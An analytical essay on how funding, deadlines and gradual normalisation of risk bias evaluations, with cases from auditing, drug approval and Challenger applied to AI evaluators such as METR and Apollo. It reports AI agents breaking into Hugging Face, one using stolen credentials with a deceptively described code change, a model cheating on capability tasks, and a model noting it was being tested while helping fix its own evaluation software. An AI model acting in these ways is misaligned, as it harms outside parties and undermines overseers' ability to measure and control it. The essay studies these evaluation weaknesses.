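Funding can distort a whole science even if each researcher is incorruptible. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) simulates a community of researchers testing a drug. The researchers use different methods, some of which tend to make the drug look better than it is, but each reports honestly and never changes method to please anyone. A company funds those whose methods already favour its product. The money lets them run more studies, which influence what their colleagues believe and which methods newcomers adopt. Holman and Bruner call this process industrial selection. Hiring on merit makes the distortion worse if merit is measured by number of publications.

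A simplified version shows how fast this can work. Suppose two methods are equally common, and method A favours the drug in 70% of studies and method B in 30%. Without company money, half of all studies are favourable. The company then funds everyone who uses A, doubling their output, and each new generation of researchers adopts the methods in proportion to the number of studies published with each. After three generations, users of A outnumber users of B by eight to one. They produce 94% of the studies, and 68% of all studies favour the drug, even though the drug has not changed.

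Holman and Bruner's historical case is drugs for irregular heartbeats. In the 1980s many doctors gave these drugs to people who had survived a heart attack, believing that suppressing irregular heartbeats would prevent sudden death. Manufacturers supported researchers who already believed this and measured success by counting irregular heartbeats. A large publicly funded trial later counted deaths instead, and found that two of the drugs more than doubled the death rate compared with a placebo.

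The model also matters for the definition of bias. Each researcher in it would pass the opposite-stake test, since they would have reached the same conclusion whoever had paid. The test reveals the bias only when it is applied to the whole community, by asking whether the same studies would exist if the funder had wanted the opposite answer. Declarations of interest are little help, because a researcher who used the same method long before she was funded can truthfully say that the funding did not change her work.

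### Reputation and lawsuits

Auditors sometimes warn investors about a client even though they depend on that client for fees. The most serious warning is a going-concern opinion, which expresses substantial doubt that a company can stay in business over the coming year. Clients fear it because it can deter lenders. In *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) examined over a thousand financially distressed American companies. They found no significant link between the fees a client paid, for consulting or in total, and its auditor's readiness to issue this warning. They argue that the risk of lawsuits and a damaged reputation outweighs the gain from pleasing a client.

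This is good evidence that auditors don't simply keep quiet in return for large fees, but it may not extend to less visible judgements. If a company collapses within months of a clean opinion, everyone can see that its auditor gave no warning, and investors may sue. A generous estimate in the accounts of a company that survives is unlikely to be noticed or lead to a lawsuit. Reputation had some effect even in Gujarat, where Duflo and colleagues found signs that more accurate auditors could charge higher prices. They expect it to work better in markets with only a few large auditors, but add that American experience suggests reputation is not enough without regulatory oversight.

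It is unclear how much concern for their reputation keeps AI evaluators accurate. There are few of them, and their standing with donors, governments and other researchers depends on their credibility, so a public error could do them serious harm. But an evaluator who underestimates a rare danger may never find out, because the danger may not occur, or may appear years later in a different model.

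### METR's terms of access

AI evaluators often refuse fees from developers but still depend on them for access to models and information. METR has been unusually open about how this affected its own work. In February and March 2026, it ran a pilot assessment of whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a wide range of confidential information. METR wrote a private report for each company, which then decided what confidential information METR could disclose.

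METR released the public report, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), in May. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust. The companies had no right to approve the report, whereas some of METR's earlier agreements had required METR to submit evaluations for approval. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response. Still, METR writes that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

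One reason is that a company could withdraw on any grounds, without the public learning of it, until it had approved the use of its confidential information. Such withdrawals can bias a set of reports even if every sentence in them is true. Suppose that ten companies enter an assessment, four of them have serious problems, and two of those four withdraw. The published report then covers eight companies and finds serious problems at two, or 25%, when the true figure is 40%. Readers couldn't correct for this without knowing how many companies had entered.

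Companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it calls subjective. It did not note the removal of some details that supported its main claims. Readers therefore have METR's assurance that nothing important to the conclusions is missing, but they cannot count the deletions or tell whether the deleted details would make the risk look higher or lower.

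The remaining constraint came from METR's own choices. In some cases it left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies and set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. METR acknowledges that its need for strong working relationships with companies influenced smaller judgement calls as well as the design of the pilot, including the silent exit. It still stands by its claims and conclusions.

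That assurance is somewhat credible, because METR volunteered the information that lets others question it, and the main conclusion was hardly flattering to the companies. But an evaluator who had given in to pressure without noticing would offer the same assurance. The omitted claims are the hardest part to assess. Leaving out weak and marginal claims is sound practice, but METR describes doing so only with unflattering ones. Readers cannot tell whether it also left out weak praise, which would make the rule fair, or kept it, which would tilt the report towards the companies.

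METR's terms have improved over time. It did its early work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude under non-disclosure agreements, and *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* says it had no right to share its findings outside the companies. When it evaluated GPT-5, it could publish with redactions, which METR staff member Sato listed publicly and said did not affect the conclusions. Anthropic has since given up the right to block METR's assessments of the company, as UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports, though evaluators on its lowest tier of access still need permission to publish. OpenAI has promised to bring external evaluators into the company in a similar way.

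### How AI evaluators are funded

METR relies mainly on donations. It lists the Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the British government's AI Security Institute among its supporters, and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. In August 2026 it announced commitments of about $71 million over six months. In all of 2024 it received $13.6 million in contributions, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

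METR accepts no money from AI companies, but it uses large amounts of free access to their models, both for evaluations and for its own research. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, its founder, Barnes, cited this access as an example of why METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". Her other example was donations from individual employees of AI companies, which METR was then willing to accept within limits. It has since ruled out donations from employees of frontier AI companies.

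Other evaluators have closer commercial ties. Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their developers, began with philanthropic support, including a grant of about $2.2 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy. In January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social mission, and that it had raised money from venture investors. It still evaluates frontier models, while a separate product team builds tools for monitoring AI agents. Its priority customers are companies at the frontier of developing or using those agents. Apollo could therefore evaluate an AI developer and also sell it products, much like an auditor that does consulting work for a company it audits. Apollo has reserved board seats for directors who are independent of the firm and its funders and are allowed to put the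 mission first. Whether this safeguard is enough will depend partly on how much of Apollo's income comes from companies it evaluates.

Vals AI, a for-profit company that builds benchmarks for work in particular industries, announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026. Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, has the most direct tie to Anthropic, which pays for Faculty's staff to test safeguards and models inside Anthropic. Anthropic justified this by citing the urgency of the work and acknowledged that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. It thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

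Funders can also influence an evaluation by supporting the creation of the test. The nonprofit Epoch AI created FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, with support from OpenAI, but didn't disclose this until 20 December 2024. *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025) reports that the delay drew allegations of impropriety. Until the disclosure, others lacked this reason to check whether the problems favoured OpenAI's models, though the delay doesn't prove that they did.

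Evaluators who refuse a developer's money can still have other ties to AI companies. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that an evaluator may hold shares from a previous job at an AI company, or may hope to work for one later. Such careers are common in a small field. METR's staff, for example, includes former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Infobae, *Quién está detrás de METR*, 2026). These are also the people most likely to understand how the companies' models work, so METR would lose expertise if it strictly banned such ties. Its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest.

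Philanthropic funding can also give evaluators a stake in the results. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht observes that many evaluators share funders with policy groups that campaign for mandatory evaluations, which would bring the evaluators more work. He also argues that frightening results attract the most attention from the media, and sometimes from developers, for whom a dangerous ability is also proof of a powerful product. Industrial selection could therefore work in two directions. Donors worried about catastrophe may fund researchers whose honest methods tend to find danger, while companies may give access to researchers whose methods tend not to. These effects may not cancel out, because a well-funded evaluator without access has little to test.

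AI developers and philanthropists already pool money in the AI Safety Fund, which they set up in late 2023 and which has over $10 million. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio among the recipients. Pooling weakens the tie between an evaluator's income and any single company's approval. It resembles the central payment in Gujarat, but there the plants also lost the power to choose their auditors, and someone else repeated the measurements. An AI developer that pays into a common fund can still decide which evaluators to give access to and whether to invite them back.

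## How deadlines and scarce resources narrow an evaluation

An AI company that gives evaluators access to its model also sets their deadline. Whether the deadline biases the evaluation towards launching depends on what happens by default when time runs out. An evaluator who hasn't finished could conclude that nobody knows enough to release the model. But if the launch goes ahead unless someone objects, every test that nobody had time to run counts in favour of launching. The same shortage of time would delay the launch if the company had to complete a list of tests first.

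### How a date changes the tests

Evaluators begin with an open question, such as whether a model could help someone make a weapon. Once they have a deadline, the question becomes what they can check by then. Quick tests of predictable length are easy to schedule. Evaluators cut slow tests first, such as trials with human participants or open-ended searches for unexpected behaviour, because these take the most time and may not finish by the deadline. They are often also the tests most likely to find something new. The executive who receives the results may see only a statement that the evaluators found no sign of danger, with no indication of whether they looked for a week or a month.

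Suppose a model has a dangerous ability and evaluators have five tests for it. Four quick tests take a day each, and each has a 15% chance of detecting the ability. The fifth takes three weeks and has a 70% chance. If the tests' errors are independent, the four quick tests together miss the ability 52% of the time (0.85⁴), while all five miss it 16% of the time. A team with only a week would complete four of the five tests, which sounds thorough, but it would be more than three times as likely to miss the ability as a team that ran all five.

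A clean result from a short evaluation should reassure people less than one from a full evaluation. If one model in ten has a dangerous ability and the tests never raise false alarms, a clean result on all five tests lowers the probability that a model has the ability from 10% to 1.7%, while a clean result on only the four quick tests lowers it to 5.5%.

### Drug approvals before a deadline

The best records on deadlines come from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether new drugs may be sold in the United States. Under agreements with the pharmaceutical industry that date from 1992, the FDA collects fees from drug companies and promises to decide on 90% of new applications within ten months. In March 2008, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported that 14% of the drugs approved close to a deadline later had a severe safety problem, meaning that they left the market or received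 a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label. The figure for other drugs was 3%.

The FDA objected that the data contained mistakes. Carpenter admitted omitting four or five black box warnings, but replied that the agency's own records had missed many too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures for 1993 to 2005 as 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of the 226 others. The correction reduced the ratio between the two rates from nearly five to three. The comparison depends on few cases, about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second.

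In a later study of FDA approvals, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) again found that decisions clustered before deadlines and that the drugs approved then had more safety problems. Neither study assigned deadlines at random, however. Drugs with doubtful safety probably take longer to review, so they may be more likely to still be under review as the deadline approaches. They would have caused more harm no matter when the FDA approved them.

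Holidays offer a partial way around this problem, because a drug's risks have no obvious connection with holiday dates. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before major national holidays, although no quota, incentive or reporting rule required it. According to NBER's *Exploring the Timing of Reviews and Approvals of New Drugs* (2020), the December surges account for about 20% of approvals, whereas the whole month would have about 8% if approvals were spread evenly over the year. Drugs approved in the surges were associated with more hospitalisations, life-threatening incidents and deaths, particularly the drugs that regulators had rushed most. Cohen and colleagues think that regulators hurry to meet internal targets tied to the calendar.

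Regulators may still choose which applications to clear before a holiday, so the difficulty has not gone away entirely. The studies also measure harm from approved drugs, so they can't be used to determine whether deadlines also lead to hasty rejections. But the holiday surges are a good example of pressure without an order, since the regulators seem to have set these deadlines for themselves.

### Time budgets in auditing

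Accounting firms give auditors a time budget for each step of an audit. In surveys since the 1970s, many auditors have admitted to premature sign-off, marking a step as complete without having done all the work. Others have admitted to skimming documents or accepting a weak explanation from the client. An auditor who signs off early knows the step is unfinished, so this is closer to fraud than to sincere bias. The milder shortcuts are harder to classify, because an auditor who is short of time can honestly come to think the client's explanation is good enough.

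Some auditors instead finish the work in their own time and don't record the hours. The audit is then sound, but next year's budget looks adequate when it isn't, so the next team faces the same pressure. These surveys depend on what auditors are willing to admit, and they don't show how often auditors missed an error because they skipped a step.

### Testing periods at AI companies

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of its model GPT-4o into one week to meet a launch date in May. Members of the safety team said they had felt pressured to hurry. One source, quoted by Futurism from the Post's report, said OpenAI had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. A member of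 the testing team said there had been enough time because the team had rehearsed the tests in "dry runs", but agreed that the work had been squeezed and said the team had decided not to do it that way again.

Both accounts could be true. A team that has practised can complete every planned test in a week and still have no time to investigate an unexpected result.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that testers had only days to evaluate OpenAI's o3, compared with six months for GPT-4. People involved said the work was less thorough and lacked resources. OpenAI had also promised to check for misuse with specially trained versions of its models, which requires custom data and outside experts, but the newspaper found that it had done this only for older, less capable models. This supports the idea that demanding tests are cut first. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI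 accelerates AI development* includes OpenAI's reply that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led the company's safety systems, said it had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

Published testing periods don't show a steady decline. The table uses miclchen's list in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* and adds METR's work on Mythos 5.1. An AI model compiled the list from company documents, and a person spot-checked it.

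| Model | Outside tester | Time |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (September 2024) | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days |
| o3 (April 2025) | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
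| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) | METR | 10 business days |

These evaluators did different kinds of work, and many companies publish no testing period at all, so the table may not be representative. Still, every period in it is shorter than the 20 business days that the European Union's code of practice for AI gives as the minimum for most serious risks. The time that the companies' own staff had is harder to determine. Anthropic, for example, tests successive versions of a model throughout its training, so its evaluation has no clear first day.

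The number of days of access can also overstate how much testing is possible. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that some testers were getting days of access instead of the weeks they used to get. Often several of them shared one capped connection to the model, and they reached the cap before they could run a large test. Costs were rising too. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp builds evaluations, was asked for a harder hacking benchmark based on unpublished software flaws, and one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000.

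### Claude Opus 4.6 and its own tests

Evaluators can report on a short test in different ways. Apollo Research received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second on 26 January, ten days before the launch. It found no flagrant misbehaviour, but the model's output often included remarks that it was probably being tested. Because these were so frequent, Apollo thought it could learn little without substantial further experiments, which would have taken significant time. Apollo therefore gave no formal assessment, and it and Anthropic wrote that the testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment, meaning whether the model's aims and conduct match what its developers intend.

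The UK AI Security Institute did report a result after its three working days. It found no case in which the model sabotaged safety research, but cautioned that it had tried only a limited number of scenarios and that the model might behave differently outside a test. Both statements are careful, but a reader who remembers only that two outside organisations found nothing alarming has counted Apollo's unfinished work as a second clean result.

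Anthropic disclosed that its staff had used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that evaluated it, analyse the results and fix problems "under time pressure". A model with hidden aims could in principle use such work to make itself look safer. Anthropic also warned that teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand if schedules stay compressed. The model had outgrown most of the existing tests for the threshold on automating AI research, and the company relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey to assess it.

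Anthropic did not consider the use of Opus 4.6 a significant risk, for two reasons. It thought models trained by its current methods were unlikely to have dangerous, coherent aims of their own, and it had found no evidence of such aims in this one. The second reason is partly circular, because some of the evidence it examined may have come through software that the model had helped to repair. The British institute's tests are more independent but brief. A more ordinary risk is that the model made mistakes and a hurried person approved them, which could have raised or lowered a score.

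### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym when the agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited outsiders to examine how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt, of the nonprofit Redwood Research, managed to do in six days on site.

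About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. The investigators received roughly 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is about three-quarters of an English word). At 250 words a minute, a person would need 100 hours to read one transcript of two million tokens, so three people working ten hours a day for six days could have read fewer than two transcripts of that length.

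They therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of access that OpenAI provided free. The agents produced well over a thousand pages, which failed to highlight the main findings. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Greenblatt wrote afterwards, in a post that Mother Jones quotes, that the output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

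GPT-5.6 Sol also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack, so the investigators were using it partly to analyse the misconduct of other copies of itself. They noticed that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and the model's analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR found no specific instance of the model lying in its analysis, but was not confident that investigators would have noticed if it had. METR thought that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that an investigation like this would have been "completely infeasible" in six days without AI.

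The investigation also offers a rare chance to see what extra time adds to an evaluation. OpenAI had planned for two days, from 29 to 31 July, but invited the investigators back twice in August after they pointed out gaps in the data. On the first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. They didn't receive a set covering most of the agents on the message board until the third visit. They revised and expanded their report substantially after each return visit. Each return also brought more data or faster access to the analysis model, so we can't attribute the improvement to the extra days alone. But a report published after the first two days would have relied on less than a quarter of the transcripts.

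However long the investigation lasted, it would not have covered whether OpenAI's safeguards worked or how the behaviour had arisen in training, because neither was among the seven questions that OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on. The period under review ended on 13 July, although the agents compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after that date. METR stated these limits clearly, and the lack of findings about the safeguards is not evidence that they worked.

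### Automation and rehearsal

In its replies of 2024 and 2025, OpenAI in effect argued that a short final testing period is enough if a company has rehearsed and automated its tests. This argument has considerable merit. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic used an earlier Claude model to conduct and score about 2,400 investigations of each model it compared, far more than its staff could have done by hand. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes automated attacks on the model and repeated checks against methods that had defeated its safeguards in earlier rounds. Machines can run such checks overnight. A team that has practised them also has fewer decisions to make in the last week, so wishful thinking has less chance to influence the evaluation.

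However, rehearsal works only for dangers that somebody has already thought of, and new models keep behaving in ways that spoil the prepared tests. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours (with an interval from 13 to 11,400) if it discarded the attempts that involved cheating.

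METR did not consider any of these numbers robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on other scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. It did not blame a lack of time for the failed measurement, and more days with the same tasks would not have helped much. METR would have needed tasks on which the model could not cheat, and those take time to build.

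Automated scores also need people to interpret them. In an exercise with deliberately misaligned models, Anthropic found that it needed human reviewers to tell some of the dangerous models from others that were merely erratic. Errors can also survive until after a launch. OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's results on a health benchmark 19 days after release because it had misconfigured the test, and Anthropic lowered several of Opus 4.6's scores when a better detector found more cheating. These errors are weak evidence against automation, because Anthropic's corrections were at most a quarter of a percentage point and such errors can happen even when nobody is rushed.

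Automation therefore seems to justify shortening the repeated part of an evaluation, but not the part in which people investigate unexpected results. A company could keep final testing brief if an unexplained result automatically postponed the launch. It could also start testing earlier. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that outside testing should take place during training, since a misaligned model can do harm before release, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. Earlier testing would also give evaluators time to build a new test when an old one fails, though the company would still decide when they could begin.

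## How exceptions become the accepted standard

If a team skips a test to meet a deadline and the launch goes well, the next team can cite that success as a precedent for skipping the same test. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to treat departures from a standard as acceptable because nothing bad has yet followed. She described it in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of how NASA came to launch the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people on board died.

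### The booster seals

Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's two booster rockets in sections. At each joint, a primary rubber O-ring kept hot gas from escaping, and a second ring served as a backup. The design allowed for no damage to either ring. On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, gas burned about a twentieth of an inch off one of the primary rings.

The engineers cut pieces out of test rings and found that a ring could still seal a joint after losing 0.095 inches. They also calculated that gas could burn away at most 0.090 inches before the flow stopped. Because of these results and the backup ring, they classified the damage as an acceptable risk.

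Vaughan found that the same sequence kept recurring. A sign of danger appeared, NASA acknowledged it, engineers reviewed the evidence, managers accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew again. The safe flight then counted as evidence at the next review that the risk was acceptable. In January 1985, after unusually cold nights in Florida, hot gas blew past primary O-rings and left soot behind them. That April, gas burned through a primary O-ring and damaged its backup. NASA responded with a launch constraint, which barred flights until the problem was resolved, but then waived it for every later flight, including Challenger's last.

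Vaughan found that managers had mostly followed the safety rules, though she had expected to find them breaking rules to keep to a schedule. NASA lowered its standard through the process that was supposed to protect it. Engineers wrote the analyses, managers presented them at the required reviews, and the waiver was itself an approved procedure.

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, objected to the analyses in which engineers had claimed a safety factor of three because the damage reached only a third of the depth at which a ring would fail. A ring that should not burn at all has no safety margin once it starts to burn, and Feynman took the damage as a sign that the engineers did not understand the joint.

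The record of safe flights was also weaker evidence than it looked. Challenger's last flight was the shuttle programme's 25th. If every flight had carried a 4% risk of disaster, there would still have been a 38% chance (0.96²⁴) of the first 24 all returning safely.

### The night before the launch

On 27 January, engineers expected the rings to be at about 29°F (−2°C) at launch. The coldest launch until then had been at 53°F (12°C). In a teleconference that evening, Thiokol's engineers argued that cold rubber might be too stiff to seal the joints, and the company recommended waiting for at least 53°F. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, replied that gas had also got past a ring at 75°F, and asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's staff left the line for about half an hour, during which a senior manager told the head of engineering to take off his engineering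 hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then voted to launch.

Vaughan interprets what happened that evening as a product of NASA's culture. After years of accepting damaged O-rings, the participants expected anyone who objected to prove the danger with numbers. The engineers suspected the cold but could not show a clear link between temperature and damage, and some of their own earlier analyses had supported flying.

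Before the Challenger launch, engineers could have shown the link between cold and O-ring damage with data they already had. Their discussion focused on the seven flights with damaged rings, which had launched at 53°F to 75°F and showed no obvious pattern. The commission that investigated the accident later added the flights without damage. All four launches at 63°F or below had damaged rings, compared with three of the 20 launches at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven with damage was about 0.3% (35 in 10,626).

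Other accounts put more weight on pressure. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their recommendation at NASA's urging, against the views of their engineers, to accommodate a major customer. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that Vaughan's emphasis on culture obscures the role of power. Feynman compared the flights to Russian roulette, in which the players lower their standards after each escape. At least one engineer had not come to see the damage as normal. In July 1985, Roger Boisjoly warned Thiokol's management in a memo that a failed joint could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order".

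Culture seems to explain why NASA flew with damaged rings for years while following its own procedures. Pressure seems to better explain the evening before the launch, when a contractor withdrew a safety recommendation half an hour after its customer had criticised it. But earlier decisions had made damaged rings acceptable, which is partly why the managers could overrule the engineers so easily.

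### Experiments on near misses and gradual change

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested whether people learn from lucky escapes. Participants, including NASA staff, judged a fictional manager who had skipped checks on an unmanned spacecraft. In one version, the mission went smoothly. In another, a design flaw caused a problem, but the spacecraft survived because the sun happened to be in the right position. In a third, the spacecraft was lost. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the lucky escape as after the smooth mission, and lower after the loss, although the manager had made the same decisions in all three versions.

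In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a probable dust storm, knowing that a severe storm had a 40% chance of wrecking its wheels. Some also learned that the rover had survived earlier storms. About three-quarters of this group chose to drive, compared with fewer than one in five of the others. Knowing about the earlier storms made the risk feel smaller, even though the stated odds had not changed. Even at those odds, a rover would survive three severe storms in a row 22% of the time.

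Outside the laboratory, nobody knows the true odds, so a safe outcome is some evidence of safety. The mistake is to treat a near miss as an ordinary success and ignore the warning in it.

Francesca Gino and Max Bazerman studied gradual change in *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed* (2009). Participants approved or rejected another person's estimates of the money in a series of jars, and earned more if they approved high estimates. The estimates rose by 40 cents a round for some participants, while for others they stayed accurate for ten rounds and then jumped by $4. Both groups ended up seeing the same inflated figures, but participants approved them more often when the increase had been gradual.

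This result needs some caution, because Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after an investigation into data manipulation in four other papers. Gino denies manipulating data. A different team, Welsh and colleagues, found a similar pattern in people's own cheating in 2015. About 60% of participants who had first had chances to cheat for smaller sums went on to cheat for $2.50, compared with about 30% of those who hadn't.

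In *The normalization of deviance in healthcare delivery* (2010), the bioethicist John Banja describes an operation in which an anaesthetist switched off a patient's ventilator for what should have been a few seconds, so that the surgeon could take an X-ray, and then failed to switch it back on. Someone had silenced the alarms indefinitely, possibly because the staff found the beeping irritating, so none sounded. The patient suffered severe brain damage and later died. Silencing alarms does no harm when nothing goes wrong, so staff can do it for a long time and see only the benefit.

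### Tests that Claude Opus 4.6 outgrew

AI companies have to change their tests as models improve, which makes it hard to tell drift from progress. Under the policy that applied to Claude Opus 4.6, a model crossed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". Anthropic checked this with tests that ruled out the ability if a model failed them. A model that passed needed closer scrutiny.

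In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had "just barely" reached the point where the tests could no longer easily rule out that it had crossed the threshold. The company therefore also surveyed 18 staff who used the model heavily, and none thought it could replace an entry-level researcher.

Opus 4.6 went further three months later. On a task to speed up code, it achieved a 427-fold improvement with experimental software around it and 190-fold with the standard software. Anthropic had estimated that a 300-fold improvement would take an expert about 40 hours. On a set of small research projects, the model scored 0.61, just above the rule-out threshold of 0.60. It still fell short on some tests, such as writing a compiler, where it passed 66% of the harder checks and the threshold was 90%.

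Anthropic therefore planned to discontinue most of these tests. Passing them was meant to lead to closer scrutiny, not to prove that a model could do a researcher's job. But that scrutiny rested primarily on a survey of 16 staff.

### The survey of 16 staff

Anthropic asked the 16 staff members whether the model had a more than 50% chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better software and tools around it. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do it. Almost a third of them therefore suggested that the model was at or near the threshold.

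Anthropic contacted all five. It explained that several had given other answers that seemed inconsistent, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. It later reported that the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. The published result was that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

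It was reasonable to contact people about inconsistent answers, but the follow-up was one-sided because Anthropic rechecked only the answers that would have made the release harder. A balanced check would also have looked for inconsistencies among the other eleven, such as someone calling replacement unlikely while reporting that the model did most of their work.

Anthropic had also not decided in advance how many positive answers would count as crossing the threshold, though it expected a model above the threshold to receive "many" from staff across most fields. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi asked how many would have forced the company to act, and wondered whether the follow-up had in effect reminded the five how important it was not to answer yes.

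The choice of participants is harder to criticise. Anthropic included people who used the model less than the heavy users it had surveyed in November, because it thought heavy users' work might be unusually easy to automate. It acknowledged that less experienced users might know less about what the model could do. Five people in the new sample first gave answers that pointed towards the threshold, whereas Anthropic had reported none in November, so the change did not make the first answers more convenient for the company.

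Anthropic had other reasons for ruling out the threshold. Staff reported that the model lacked "taste" in finding simple solutions, struggled to revise its plans and lost track of large bodies of code. Records of internal use showed the model failing many tasks that an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. Still, Anthropic called the case for ruling out the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model".

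Anthropic's best defence is that the verdict made little practical difference. For models above the threshold, its policy required a certain level of security, which Opus 4.6 already had, and a written case that the risks from a misaligned model were under control. Anthropic wrote that case anyway, as it had promised in November to do for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so that its compliance would not depend on a difficult judgement about the threshold. This is a strong defence of releasing the model, though it does not make the survey a better measurement.

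### METR's review

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May, examines Anthropic's February 2026 report and describes survey wording that the system card had left out. The lowest answer staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 had put the probability at 40%, they would all have had to choose that answer, and Anthropic could still have reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting staff enter any percentage. In February, thezvi had made the same objection, arguing that a 10% chance should be enough to stop a company from ruling the threshold out.

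The survey's wording may also have encouraged reassuring answers. Staff read at the start that the survey was one of the main inputs for "ruling out or in" the next safety level. The main question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

METR classed the wording, the follow-up and the small sample as minor issues, and the coarse answer options as a significant one. It also doubted that staff could accurately judge AI's effect on their own work, because its earlier experiments with software developers had shown how hard this is. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. One of the five never answered the question directly, and Anthropic had counted that missing answer as a no.

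METR also questioned whether ruling out full automation was enough. If models ran all the experiments while people only chose the direction of research, AI progress could still accelerate dangerously.

METR still accepted Anthropic's low estimate of the risk because of later evidence from its own tests of the model and from months of public use, which had produced no credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating a field of research. In a separate review of the model's sabotage risk, METR (2026) wrote that it would have been less confident without several weeks of public use free of major incidents.

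This reasoning resembles NASA's use of safe flights as evidence, but it is sounder when applied to what the model can do. Many people would have tried to automate research with Opus 4.6, and somebody would probably have noticed if it had worked. A few weeks without a known incident are much weaker evidence against rare acts of sabotage, especially ones that a model might conceal. Both kinds of evidence came only after the release, so neither could have justified Anthropic's decision at the time.

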